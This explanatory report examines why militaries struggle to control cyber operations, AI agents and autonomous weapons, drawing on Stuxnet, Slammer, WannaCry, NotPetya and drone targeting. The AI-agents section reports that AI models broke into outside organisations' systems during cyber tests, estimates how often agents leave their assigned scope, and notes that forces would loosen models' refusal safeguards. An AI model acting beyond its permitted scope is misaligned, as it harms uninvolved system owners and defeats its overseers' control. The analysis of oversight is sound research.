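# Why armed forces struggle to keep control of cyber, AI and neurotechnologies

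## What it means to control a military technology

Armed forces control a military technology when they can make it do what they intend and keep it from doing other things. They have spent centuries learning to do this with guns, ships and aircraft. They are now adopting cyber tools, artificial intelligence (AI) and neurotechnology, meaning devices that read or alter brain activity, and in each case they may be unable to foresee, confine, observe or stop what the technology does. Code that an army writes to disable one enemy network may spread to hospitals in countries outside the war. A drone that chooses its own targets may mistake a tractor for a tank after losing its radio link. A soldier who steers a machine through a headset that reads brain signals may trigger a command without meaning to.

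Cyber tools are programs and techniques for entering, spying on, altering or disabling an opponent's computers. *The Future Digital Battlefield and Challenges for Humanitarian Protection* (Lahmann, 2022) lists military uses that include planting malware in weapons systems, attacking reconnaissance systems and disrupting digital infrastructure, the last of which was first seen in the 2008 war between Russia and Georgia. Its examples differ in how well the attackers seem to have controlled the effects. Stuxnet, the malware that the United States and Israel used to sabotage uranium enrichment at Natanz in Iran, arguably did less damage than an air strike with the same aim would have. Other operations, against civilian assets, had serious and probably unintended effects in many countries.

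Armed forces use AI in weapons and in the software that helps staff plan and decide. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A decision-support system gathers data and proposes targets or actions to a human, who decides. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) reports that militaries already use loitering munitions (drones that circle an area before diving on a target) with AI that helps recognise targets. A human usually approves the attack, though reports from Ukraine indicate that its army uses some that strike without approval in the last stage of flight. Another kind of AI system, the AI agent, pursues a goal over many steps using tools such as a command line or a browser.

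Neurotechnology is the least mature of these fields in military use. A brain-computer interface turns brain signals into commands, for instance to move a cursor or direct a drone, while other devices stimulate the brain to change alertness or mood. In 2022, Lahmann placed cybernetically enhanced soldiers only "perhaps at some point in the future". Control is also a different question here, because the device sits between a soldier's intention and action. A commander may have to ask whether a person's decision to give the order to fire, or to refuse, was fully their own.

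In this report, "control gap" means the difference between the control over a technology that the mission and the law require and the control that a force actually has. The term is not an established one. Both the required and the actual control vary with circumstances. For example, an anti-missile gun that fires by itself at fast-moving objects needs little supervision on a warship in empty sea but a great deal beside a busy airport.

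### How armed forces normally keep control

Most military control is control over people. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) quotes a military definition of control as the authority a commander exercises over part of the activities of subordinate organisations, together with responsibility for implementing orders. The chain of command gives every soldier a superior who can issue orders and must answer for them.

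Armed forces apply that general authority through increasingly detailed instruments. Vestner (2021), in *Military Operations and Artificial Intelligence*, explains that doctrine sets out a force's accepted methods and values, plans allocate tasks and units, rules of engagement authorise or limit the use of force on a particular mission, and orders direct a specific unit to act. Rules of engagement combine military aims, political limits and law, and the lower ranks often receive only a simplified version on a memory card. Vestner thinks commanders could govern AI systems in much the same way. The rules could set a geographical zone, permitted tasks, time checks and targets that the system must never engage, and programmers could build some of these limits into the software. The rules could also require an operator to refer unforeseen situations up the chain of command.

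Attacks go through a further procedure, the targeting cycle. In the US version, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff set out in a student guide, planners start from the desired end state and the commander's objectives, develop and prioritise targets, and analyse which capabilities could produce the effect the commander wants. The commander then decides and assigns forces, units plan and carry out the mission, and staff assess the result before the cycle starts again. (The wording of the later steps follows the Field Artillery Association's *Combined Lethal/Nonlethal Engagement Methodology*, a six-phase method that fits within the joint cycle.) This planned approach is called deliberate targeting. When a target appears with too little warning for it, forces use dynamic targeting, a faster sequence of finding, fixing, tracking, targeting, engaging and assessing. The researcher Ekelhof, in *Autonomous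 weapons* (2018), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), attributes the difference between the two simply to time.

Armed forces can control a weapon only if they know what it does. Engineers test it under stated conditions until they can say how far it strays and how often it fails, and crews train with it until they know how it behaves. States that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must also review, under Article 36, whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all uses.

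International humanitarian law (IHL), which limits how wars are fought, sets the minimum that all these procedures must ensure. Distinction requires attackers to target only fighters and military objectives. Proportionality prohibits attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Precautions require attackers to verify targets, choose means that spare civilians, and cancel or suspend an attack that proves unlawful. An attacker who cannot predict or steer an attack will struggle to comply with any of these rules.

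### Five conditions of control

These procedures need to give a force five abilities, whatever the technology. The list is this reference's own and has no official standing.

1. Foresee what the technology will do.
2. Confine its effects.
3. Observe it.
4. Intervene in time.
5. Establish afterwards what happened.

An artillery shell is relatively easy to control. Before firing, the crew can use the charge, barrel angle and weather to calculate roughly where it will land, and firing tables give the scatter around that point. Its blast and fragments reach a limited distance, and it does not copy itself or spread to other places. A forward observer or small drone watches where the rounds fall so that the crew can correct their aim. If something goes wrong, investigators can examine the gun's log, the recorded order and the crater.

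Even an artillery shell only weakly meets the condition of intervention, because nobody can recall it in flight. Gunners can cease fire between rounds, so they control the fire mission as a whole but not a round already in the air. Armies accept this because they can predict and confine the effects of each round fairly well. Strength on one condition can therefore make up for weakness on another, up to a point that depends on who lives near the target.

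The checklist leaves out human error. A dud shell can kill a farmer years later, which is a failure to confine the weapon in time. But a gun in perfect order will also destroy a family's house if someone reads out the wrong grid reference. Newer weapons are not worse on every item in the checklist. An operator with a working data link to a loitering munition can watch the target until the last seconds and call off the dive, which gunners have never been able to do with a shell.

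### The arithmetic of stopping in time

Intervention lends itself to a simple calculation. A human can prevent a harm only if

*t*(detect) + *t*(decide) + *t*(transmit) < *t*(harm)

Here *t*(detect) is the time until someone notices the fault, *t*(decide) is the time that person takes to choose a response, *t*(transmit) is the time the order takes to reach the machine and take effect, and *t*(harm) is the time from the start of the fault to the harm itself. Suppose a drone will hit the wrong vehicle 20 seconds after locking on to it. An operator who takes 8 seconds to notice and 10 to decide, over a link that takes 5, is 3 seconds too late. If the link took 1 second, the same operator would succeed with a second to spare. If the enemy jams the link, *t*(transmit) has no upper limit, and noticing the fault sooner does not help the operator stop the drone.

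When a fault keeps producing harm, the question becomes how much of it occurs before the stop:

harm before the stop ≈ rate of harmful actions × time taken to stop them

The number of mistakes a system makes before someone stops it is roughly its error rate multiplied by how long it runs. A system that makes 2 wrong engagements a minute will make 20 if it runs for 10 minutes. This overestimates the harm from a launcher with six missiles, which can make at most six mistakes. It far underestimates the harm from anything that spreads. If the number of infected computers doubles every minute, one becomes about a thousand in 10 minutes. A commander can reduce the harm by stopping the system faster or by limiting how much it can do per minute.

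Chin and colleagues reach the same point from cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. They argue that keeping control requires sensing, deciding and intervening repeatedly, fast enough to keep up with changes in the surroundings. In their example, a thermostat that measures the temperature once a year will let the room freeze, even with a powerful heater and flawless logic. In war, the surroundings may themselves speed up. Vestner reports the worry that AI could accelerate fighting until humans can no longer follow it, a scenario known as battlefield "singularity" or "hyperwar".

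The inequality is a necessary but weak condition for control, because an operator can always shorten *t*(decide) by pressing the button without thinking, and so act well within the deadline.

### Competing accounts of human control

Theories of human control disagree about how much thought control requires, who must do the thinking, and when. The dominant phrase in the debate, "meaningful human control", came out of an argument about British drones. In a 2011 doctrine note, the Ministry of Defence described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors as "only a small technical step", and as entirely legal provided that the controlling system properly assessed the principles of international humanitarian law. *Killer Robots* (2013), a reply by the British campaign group Article 36, which shares its name with the treaty provision on legal review, called for a treaty requiring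 meaningful human control over every individual attack. It set out three requirements for such control. The operator and those who plan the attack need adequate information about the target area, the reasons for proposing each target, the mission's objectives and the weapon's effects in that setting. A human must start the attack by a positive action. And the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

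Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Filling the Empty Box* credits the group with making meaningful human control central to the debate. The phrase then spread, but *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), observes that people dropped the words "over individual attacks". This made it unclear whether humans were supposed to control the weapon system, its critical functions or each attack. The difference matters because a commander may control a weapon, in the sense of being able to switch it on and off, and know nothing about the, say, forty attacks it makes in between.

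Another objection is legal. The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway* points out that the law of armed conflict already requires combatants to gather information about the target and the weapon's effects, so this part of the standard adds nothing. That seems right, but the proposal's new demand was for human control over each individual attack. Article 36 conceded from the start that existing law does not explicitly require this.

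A common shorthand classifies weapons by whether a human is in, on or off the decision "loop". Bode describes a human in the loop as someone who must authorise the release of force, and a human on the loop as a supervisor who may have only a time-limited veto. Off the loop, the system identifies, tracks and attacks without human involvement. She warns that a person at the end of the process may provide only the appearance of control, since the label doesn't describe that person's skills, frailties or workload. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* also notes that a human's presence guarantees little when systems operate far beyond human pace and scale. If a veto expires before the operator can meet the timing condition, the operator cannot use it to stop an attack.

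In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to specify the conditions for real human control. They start from a philosophical theory that people are responsible for an action when it results from a process that responds to reasons and is their own. They then extend this theory from a single mind to people and machines acting together.

Their tracking condition requires the system to respond both to the relevant moral reasons of the humans behind it and to the relevant facts around it. The system would register children at the target if, and only if, they were there, and it would change its behaviour if the facts gave the humans reason to call off the attack. Good results alone do not prove tracking. The two philosophers cite an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies very well but was actually detecting snow in the background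 of the wolf pictures. A target recogniser with a similar fault could pass its trials and then fail when the season changed.

Their tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using a system to be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may legitimately hold them to account for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but regard its use as the commander's business, and a commander who accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. No one is in control in this case, because neither the programmers nor the commander meets both requirements.

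On this account, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, and gets the intended result, has meaningful human control. The paper rightly accepts this implication, perverse as it may sound, because such an attack is a deliberate wrong, and calling it a loss of control would only give the commander an excuse.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also take a middle position on when the human has to act. Some scholars insist on a human decision close in time to each attack, while Roorda holds that a commander who follows NATO's targeting procedures before launch has done enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control does not require closeness in time or space, but they doubt that today's commanders have the understanding he assumes. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, on how much a general would need to know, including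 whether the weapon can comply with IHL in that particular battlespace and whether an enemy could tamper with its software.

Ekelhof objects that the discussion of control has focused too much on the person who releases the weapon. Her ICRC post, part of a research project that drew on interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners, describes the pilot of an ordinary crewed F-16 sent to bomb a military compound with satellite-guided bombs on a night of cloud and heavy rain. Before take-off, other people have chosen and vetted the target, estimated the civilian harm and recommended the bombs. The pilot flies to the area from which the bomb can reach its target, which is mostly a matter of navigation, and typically never sees the compound. The computer suggests when to release the bomb, the pilot presses a switch, and the bomb steers itself to the coordinates. The pilot does not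 gather intelligence about the target or analyse the law at any point. If control has to lie with the person who releases the weapon, armed forces have lacked it on routine missions for years. Ekelhof concludes that many people share control over targeting at many stages, and that the useful question is whether the organisation as a whole controls its critical decisions.

This account is the most realistic, and it is closer to the campaigners' than it first appears. Article 36 asked that the operator "and others responsible for attack planning" have information, and those others include the people who vetted the compound. An essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law likewise maintains that the earliest version of meaningful human control never meant physical control over the weapon. But the F-16 case offers only limited reassurance about AI, because the pilot can know little only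 when other people know a great deal about a building that is not going to move. Ekelhof herself says that in dynamic targeting the operator may not know the type of target or the context. If software has also proposed the target, estimated the harm and picked the moment, sharing control among many people may mean only that each assumes someone else has checked.

In a July 2026 preprint, Chin and colleagues define control differently, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people lose control when they can no longer do this, whether or not a machine has gained any. Control requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. It also requires the ability to set and change goals, enough capacity to handle whatever the environment presents (which cyberneticists call requisite variety), and subordinate parts whose goals fit those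 of the whole. A headquarters could lack this capacity even if every one of its systems worked as designed, because proposed targets arrived faster than its staff could examine them.

On this view, control always belongs to someone and applies at some level. A force may lose a drone but keep control of the battle, or hit every target on its list but lose control of the war. The view improves on theories that consider only the single attack. Its weakness is that Chin and colleagues let whoever sets the goals decide what counts as "reliable", so a force could regain control on paper by lowering its standards. A commander may do that for the purposes of a mission, but may not relax the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions.

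## Why the effects of cyber operations are hard to confine

Unlike an artillery shell, malicious code usually survives use, so other people can find it, copy it and run it again. It also works inside software and networks that the attacker, the target and many bystanders share. Attackers therefore struggle most with the second condition of control, confining the effects, and they can fail to meet it at any stage of an operation.

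### From access to effect

Attackers first need access, which they usually get through a vulnerability, a flaw in software that lets an outsider run commands. Code that takes advantage of the flaw is called an exploit. The attackers then deliver a payload, the code that steals, alters or destroys something. In some operations the code then spreads to other machines, either by itself or under an operator's control. The effect is what happens to the target and to everything that depends on it.

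Cyber operations are hard to confine partly because military targets and civilians use the same software. According to the *Stuxnet Dossier*, by the security company Symantec, Stuxnet used four vulnerabilities in Microsoft Windows for which no patch existed. The engineers at Natanz used Windows, as did most of the world's offices and hospitals. An exploit that works on the enemy's computers will often work on everyone else's, including those of the country that built it. As long as an attacker keeps the flaw secret in order to use it, the software's maker cannot fix it.

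The payload has to recognise the right machine, which takes detailed knowledge that may go out of date. The early version of Stuxnet manipulated valves and pressure sensors. Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2017), a technical study of the attack, judges that this version was fitted so closely to the plant that, after a small change in the plant's configuration, the code would have had no effect or would have crashed in a way Iranian engineers would quickly notice. Such a failure doesn't hurt bystanders, but it leaves a commander without the effect they were counting on.

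Unknown connections between systems make the effects of a cyber operation hard to foresee. Steven Bellovin, Susan Landau and Herbert Lin give the example of an attacker who knocks out a foreign ministry's mail server that the health ministry may also use. They also observe that partial damage can do more harm than destruction, because programmers often prepare a system for losing its link to another computer, but the same system may keep working with slow or corrupted data. In *Understanding Cyber Conflict*, Perkovich and Levite consider the ability to tailor effects critical in military operations, and see formidable challenges in turning cyber capabilities into dependable weapons.

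Someone else may reuse the code after an operation, because the victim has a copy on disk. A handful of researchers at private firms worked out how Stuxnet functioned, largely in their spare moments, and an intelligence service could presumably do the same faster.

### When a stop order comes too late

Code that spreads by itself through a network is called a worm, and it leaves very little time to intervene. If the number of infected machines doubles every *d* minutes, then one infected machine becomes, after *t* minutes,

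*N*(*t*) = 2^(*t*/*d*)

If the number of infected machines doubles every minute, the worm passes one million machines after 20 minutes (2^20 is 1,048,576). A stop order that takes 30 minutes to decide and transmit arrives 10 minutes later. By then the formula gives more than a billion machines, which is probably more than the number that have the flaw, so the worm would already have run out of machines to infect.

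Slowing the worm limits the damage more than hurrying the staff does. An order that takes 15 minutes instead of 30 still leaves about 33,000 infected machines. If the designers slow the worm so that the number of infected machines doubles only every 10 minutes, a 30-minute order leaves eight.

An unknown author released the Slammer worm on 25 January 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimates, from traffic on several monitored networks, that infections doubled every 8.5 seconds during the first minute. At that pace, one infected machine would become 75,000 in about 2 minutes and 20 seconds. The outbreak slowed down, partly because copies kept targeting machines that were already infected and partly because the worm's own traffic clogged the networks it needed to spread. It still reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes.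 Moore, Paxson and colleagues counted about 75,000 infected addresses, which they regarded as a minimum.

Network operators responded to Slammer about as well as anyone could expect. Its traffic was easy to recognise and used a channel that few essential services needed. Many sites were blocking it within an hour, but by then the worm had infected almost every susceptible machine. Moore and colleagues found that the blocking relieved congestion but did nothing to limit the spread, and they concluded that only automatic defences could work against such worms. An attacker who wanted to call back a worm like this would also have had too little time to stop it spreading.

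A worm's designer can influence how fast it spreads. Code Red, which infected more than 359,000 machines in July 2001, doubled about every 37 minutes, so a stop order that took half an hour would have arrived before the first doubling. Code Red was slower than Slammer because it had to wait for a reply from each machine it tried, while Slammer fitted into a single 404-byte packet and could send copies as fast as the connection allowed. A force that insists on using a worm therefore has good reason to make it slow.

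The Slammer worm caused damage even though it had no destructive payload. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) mentions cancelled flights, failed cash machines and trouble with the data-entry terminals of the emergency service in Bellevue, Washington. Most of the disruption came from the volume of traffic the worm generated as it spread. An attacker who vets only the payload would therefore miss the spreading code, which did the harm in this case. Slammer's author also seems to have made two mistakes in the code that chose random addresses, so each copy could reach only part of the internet. The whole worm was 376 bytes long. Military tools are usually much larger, which gives testers more places to miss an error.

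### Four cases of spillover

Stuxnet had a single intended victim. Symantec began monitoring traffic to the worm's control servers in July 2010 and saw connections from more than 155 countries. By 29 September it had identified about 100,000 infected machines, about 60,000 in Iran and 40,000 elsewhere. The count excludes machines that could not reach the servers, and Iran probably blocked the traffic from late August.

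Each copy of Stuxnet kept a record of the computers it had passed through. Symantec used these records to trace 12,000 infections in the samples it collected back to ten initial infections at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. From there, the worm spread to 1,800 computer domains. Symantec attributed this to contact between the organisations and their partners.

The infection counts suggest that the attackers could have predicted little of this. The March 2010 variant accounted for 69% of the traced infections, although the attackers planted a nearly identical one in the same organisation in April. Symantec suggests that the March copy may have started in a department with laxer security, or that the recovered samples may be unrepresentative. If the first explanation is right, nobody could have forecast the spread by studying the code.

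WannaCry shows that a state can lose control of a cyber tool it keeps in storage. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed EternalBlue, an exploit for the part of Windows that shares files over a network. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017, and in April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit. On 12 May, attackers whom the US and British governments later identified as North Korean released WannaCry, which used EternalBlue to spread, encrypted people's files and demanded a ransom.

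Europol's director said that weekend that the worm had hit 200,000 victims in at least 150 countries. Britain's National Audit Office found that the attack had disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 National Health Service trusts. It reported that the health service had identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and that the estimated total was more than 19,000. The worm slowed when a security researcher registered a web address that the code checked before running, which made new copies shut down. The NSA had no part in the attack and could do nothing to stop it.

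On 27 June 2017, NotPetya used EternalBlue again. The attackers hid the worm in an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many firms used to file taxes in Ukraine. It then spread through companies' internal networks using EternalBlue, as well as passwords it found in the memory of infected machines. It displayed a ransom note, but paying gave victims no way to recover their files.

In February 2018 the White House blamed the Russian military for the NotPetya cyberattack. Moscow denies responsibility. The White House called the attack the most destructive and costly in history and said it had caused billions of dollars in damage across Europe, Asia and the Americas. According to a 2020 US indictment of six Russian officers, three victims alone, including a hospital group in Pennsylvania, lost nearly $1 billion. The Danish shipping company Maersk told its investors to expect a cost of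 $200 million to $300 million.

On 24 February 2022, as Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, attackers entered the management network of the satellite company Viasat's KA-SAT service through a badly configured remote-access device. They sent commands that overwrote data in customers' modems, rather than releasing a worm. By Viasat's account, the attack affected several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe, so most of them were outside the country under attack. In Germany, the manufacturer Enercon lost its remote connection to about 5,800 wind turbines, though the turbines kept running. Viasat said the modems were not permanently unusable, but it shipped nearly 30,000 replacements because that got people back online sooner. The European Union, Britain and the United States attributed the operation to Russia.

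### Telling a failed design from indifference

A design failure occurs when attackers try to confine the effects of an operation but fail. Sometimes attackers do not want to confine the effects, or they foresee the likely spillover and accept it. Outsiders find these cases hard to tell apart because an escaped worm looks much the same whatever the attackers intended. The best evidence is usually whether the code contains limits and whether the attackers had a narrower option.

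Stuxnet contained several limits, so its attackers do not seem to have been indifferent to bystanders. Symantec suggests that they may have thought they needed the additional infections to reach a plant with no internet connection. If so, they accepted the spillover. WannaCry, by contrast, attacked any reachable machine with the flaw it exploited, and the web address that stopped it was not meant to spare bystanders.

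NotPetya is harder to judge than the official statements imply. It entered through a Ukrainian tax program, a sensible way to reach Ukrainian firms, and it searched for victims on internal networks, whereas Slammer had searched the whole internet. The attackers may have expected this to keep it largely within Ukraine. But foreign companies also file taxes there, and their internal networks extend to other countries. The worm did not check a machine's country or owner, and a team able to build it could hardly have overlooked this. Recklessness seems to be the better explanation, though the code alone cannot prove it.

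The Viasat attackers had the firmest technical control of the four. They sent commands to modems from a management network, and the attack did not spread by itself. Viasat said it did not affect the government and airline customers the company managed directly. Either the attackers could have selected modems by country and chose not to, or they could not and went ahead even though they knew, or could have guessed, that the satellite served users across most of Europe. In both cases the main failure was the choice of target, which better code would not have fixed.

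Whether any of these operations counts in law as an "attack" is a separate and disputed question.

### Can a cyber weapon discriminate?

Bellovin, Landau and Lin reply that cyber weapons are not inherently indiscriminate. They consider a weapon discriminate if an attacker can direct it at explicitly designated targets and if, when so directed, it minimizes significant harm to anything else. They argue that the attacks on Estonia in 2007, Georgia in 2008, Iran's centrifuges and the film company Sony all met both conditions, because none did significant damage beyond the intended victims. The floods of traffic aimed at Estonian and Georgian sites did not replicate. At Sony, the attackers spent months inside the network and chose by hand which systems to wipe.

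In *A Peer Review of the Latest Bellovin Paper on Cyber Weapons*, the former NSA computer scientist Dave Aitel (2016) complained that a draft of their paper treated tools for spying and tools for attack alike as "cyber weapons", and that its treatment of proliferation added to the confusion. A spying tool does no damage anywhere if it works as planned, so including such tools in a count of successes would make cyber weapons in general look more discriminating than they are. The objection does not apply to the four attacks, which all disrupted or damaged something.

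Stuxnet is the best test of the claim because other people have studied its limits in such detail.

| Limit in Stuxnet | What it confined | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Check for a particular arrangement of industrial controllers | Sabotage, to plants that matched | Infection of ordinary computers |
| Deletion from a USB stick after the third infection | The number of computers one stick could infect | New sticks, and spread over local networks |
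| Stop date of 24 June 2012 | The total period of infection | More than two years of spread from the last known variant |
| Control servers that could send new code | Machines with an internet connection | Isolated machines, and all machines once defenders redirected the addresses |

The first limit worked, in that Stuxnet reached about 100,000 computers but is known to have caused destruction only at Natanz. It clearly meets Bellovin, Landau and Lin's standard, which many air strikes would not meet.

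The limits on infection were much weaker. Each USB stick could infect only three computers, but if each of those infected one new stick, the tenth round would reach 59,049 computers. The stop date depended on the infected machine's clock and came two years after antivirus researchers had found the worm. The attackers could use the control servers to intervene on infected machines only until others redirected the servers' addresses.

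So the verdict depends on whether an infection without sabotage is a harm. It is a small one, because the usual advice after a break-in is to wipe the machine and reinstall everything. If that took two hours for each of the 40,000 computers outside Iran, their owners together lost about 40 working years to a worm that was never meant for them. This loss is trivial compared with the damage from NotPetya, but the attackers still imposed it on people in countries with no part in the dispute.

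There are also reasons to doubt that other forces would repeat the success, starting with the time it took. Symantec estimates that the project may have taken six months and five to ten core developers, besides testers and managers, with a replica of the plant's control equipment to practise on. A force that needs an effect within days has to do without most of that.

The Stuxnet attackers also had a selfish reason to be careful, because they wanted to break centrifuges for years without anyone noticing, and damage elsewhere would have given them away. The attackers behind NotPetya wanted everyone in Ukraine to notice, so they did not have this reason for restraint.

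The most important reason may be that access to the target is hard to get. Langner reports that someone had to install the early version of Stuxnet directly or bring it in on a USB stick with an infected configuration file. That version could barely spread and had a stop date in July 2009. The later version copied itself across trusted networks. Langner infers that the attackers could no longer reach the computers of authorised staff, or that outside contractors now looked after the part of the plant the attackers were targeting. He also thinks the sophisticated spreading method made the worm much easier to discover. If he is right, the attackers gave up confinement because they had lost their earlier access, and access is seldom easier to get in a war.

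Designers have other means of confining code. They can leave out self-spreading, restrict a weapon to a list of network addresses, or encrypt the payload with a key derived from the target machine, as the developers of the Gauss spyware did. They can make the exploit, the small program that breaks in, delete itself afterwards so that the victim finds only the payload. After the operation, the attacker can tell the software's maker about the flaw, which protects bystanders from reuse of the weapon but also ends its usefulness to the attacker. *War Crimes from Cyber-Weapons* (Rowe) adds reversible damage, which the attacker can undo, and self-attribution, which lets victims know who was responsible. Secrecy hinders most of these measures. *The Ethics of Cyberweapons in Warfare* (Rowe, 2009) lists maintaining secrecy among the problems with such weapons, along with their unreliability and the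 difficulty of assessing the damage.

A contributor to War on the Rocks suggests that people may exaggerate the unintended consequences and that the effects may be temporary. Slammer's congestion and the disabled modems partly support this view. NotPetya does not, because companies replaced their machines within weeks but never recovered the billions of dollars they lost.

### What AI agents change

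In all the operations above, people either wrote the instructions in advance or entered them by hand during the operation. Each copy of Slammer, for example, tried random addresses until somebody switched the infected machine off. An AI agent chooses its own steps, so an officer who approves its goal has not seen the steps it will take.

The most obvious change is speed. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues that a cycle of observing, deciding and acting can only run at human speed while a human makes the decision. It cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a vulnerability and the first observed exploit. That average fell below one year around 2021, below one month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. The tracker measures how quickly attackers of all kinds exploit new flaws, not how fast an agent moves through a network.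 But an agent's speed still makes it hard to supervise. If an agent acts every two seconds and its supervisor needs five minutes to assess its actions, it will have taken 150 actions before the supervisor can object. If it has to wait five minutes for approval each time, the same 150 actions take 12.5 hours.

The article proposes more autonomy where effects are reversible and contained, and suggests starting with cyber because lives are less directly at stake. The distinction is good, but WannaCry led to cancelled hospital appointments, which weakens the case for starting with cyber. Attackers may also not know beforehand whether an effect will be contained. The article's example, repairing one's own isolated system, is much safer than entering someone else's.

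The Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* (2025), a post by the Dutch officers Eric Pouw and Peter Pijpers, describes AI-enabled malware that could explore a network, find paths of attack and change tactics without human input. It also describes code that keeps rewriting itself to avoid detection, which would make it harder to establish afterwards what happened. Pouw and Pijpers expect humans to remain involved in planning, but they see the quality of oversight declining in target selection, execution and monitoring. They also warn against blaming AI for difficulties that cyberspace already had. The Slammer worm, which did not use AI, spread too fast for anyone to supervise in 2003.

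An AI agent that chooses its own route through a network could in principle confine its effects better. Bellovin, Landau and Lin point out that a weapon cut off from its operators may need to gather its own intelligence to determine what it can safely do. An agent could check whether a server also supports a clinic and stop if it does, whereas Stuxnet could only compare its surroundings with a description its developers had written months earlier. This helps only if the agent stays within the limits it is given.

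Even an agent that rarely goes outside its assigned scope becomes a problem when many are deployed. For example, one agent might attack something outside that scope in 6% of its runs, and a less reliable one in 30%.

If runs are independent and each has a probability *p* of leaving its scope, the chance that at least one of *n* runs does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each agent independently has a 6% chance of going astray, a force that launches ten agents has about a 46% chance of at least one doing so. At a 30% rate, the chance is about 97%.

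Both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that their models had broken into the systems of outside organisations during cyber tests.

These incidents involved civilian models in civilian tests. They show that a model can break into systems its testers never meant it to touch, but not how often a military agent would do so or whether its operators would notice in time. An armed force would set its own instructions, restrict the agent's tools and network access, and perhaps train the model differently. Any of these could make unintended break-ins rarer. But a force that wants an agent to break into enemy systems would have to remove or loosen any safeguards that make it refuse such work.

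Armed forces publish very little about their use of AI in cyber operations. Pouw and Pijpers, writing for the Lieber Institute, mention decision-support systems that help commanders rank targets, simulate courses of action and map the links between civilian and military networks, as well as tools that look for vulnerabilities or write deceptive emails. They name no operation in which a force used these systems or tools, and they class swarms of malware that coordinate themselves as more theoretical or experimental. The public knows how well Stuxnet's limits worked because the worm escaped and private researchers examined its code, but no comparable evidence exists for a military AI agent.

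## Why autonomous weapons are hard to predict and to stop

Autonomous weapons are easier to confine than malicious code, because most run out of fuel or ammunition within hours, while an escaped computer worm can go on infecting machines for years. For armed forces, the harder problems are predicting what such a weapon will attack and stopping it if it picks the wrong target.

### From activation to impact

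Before launch, staff choose a search area, a time limit and a kind of target. Once someone activates the weapon, it repeats a cycle many times a second until it attacks or stops searching.

An autonomous weapon's sensors first collect data, such as camera images, heat, radar echoes or the signals of enemy radars. Software then classifies the data. In newer weapons this software is often a neural network, a program that learns patterns from thousands of examples instead of following rules an engineer wrote. The network might give one patch of an image a score of 0.93 for "tank", which measures how strongly the patch resembles the tanks in its training data.

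The weapon compares this result with a target profile, the set of measurable features that represents a permitted target. A profile might require a score above 0.9, a length of more than 6 metres and a position inside the search area. If the object meets every requirement, the weapon selects an aim point, steers towards it and detonates.

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) points out that people write an autonomous weapon's targeting criteria but do not choose the specific target. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, searches a wide area for radars and dives on one it finds. It recognises targets by a type of radio signal, so it will attack a matching radar whether it is in a desert or the enemy has parked it beside a school.

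Designers also have to decide how strict the profile should be. With a required score of 0.9, the weapon may ignore a tank half hidden by trees. If they lower the threshold to 0.6, it will find more tanks but also attack more tractors.

### Where each step fails

Sensors can fail, and an autonomous weapon has no crew to take over when they do, so its designers have to decide in advance how it should respond. Even with a crew, a sensor failure can be fatal. Scharre describes the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, when the airspeed sensors froze and the autopilot handed control back to the pilots. They misunderstood what the aircraft was doing, stalled it and crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

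Classification often fails under conditions that the training data did not cover. Scharre reports a study of neural networks that usually matched people at identifying objects. The researchers showed the networks patterns that people saw as static or wavy lines, and the networks classified some of them as animals or other objects with more than 99.6% confidence. A stricter confidence threshold would not have caught these errors, because a high confidence score does not mean that the network is probably right.

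Ordinary software can also fail in unfamiliar conditions. Eight American F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computer systems as they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. The date line was well known, but testing had not revealed how crossing it would affect the software.

Enemies will try to deceive a weapon's target-recognition software. In the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, people cover gas tanks with slanting plastic sheets so that Russian drones will not recognise their shape, according to the Slovene report *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi*. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* says recognition software can counter decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, but needs continual updates with real-world data as the enemy adapts. A predictable weapon can also be easier to trick,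 because the enemy can learn how it reacts.

Several machines can fail together even when each one follows its instructions. Suppose two navies patrol a strait with armed drone boats that return fire automatically. One boat mistakes a flare for a shot and fires, a boat on the other side fires back, and within seconds a dozen are shooting. Neither navy could have tested for this properly, since neither has the other's software.

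### Why jamming encourages autonomy

A jammer drowns out the radio signal between a pilot and a drone, or the satellite signals the drone uses to navigate. One way around this is to let the drone fly itself. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes software that recognises landmarks such as crossroads and can take the drone home or fly it through the jammed area. Russia's V2U drone compares its camera images with stored photographs of the terrain, according to IBTimes Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians, Marking Ominous Shift*.

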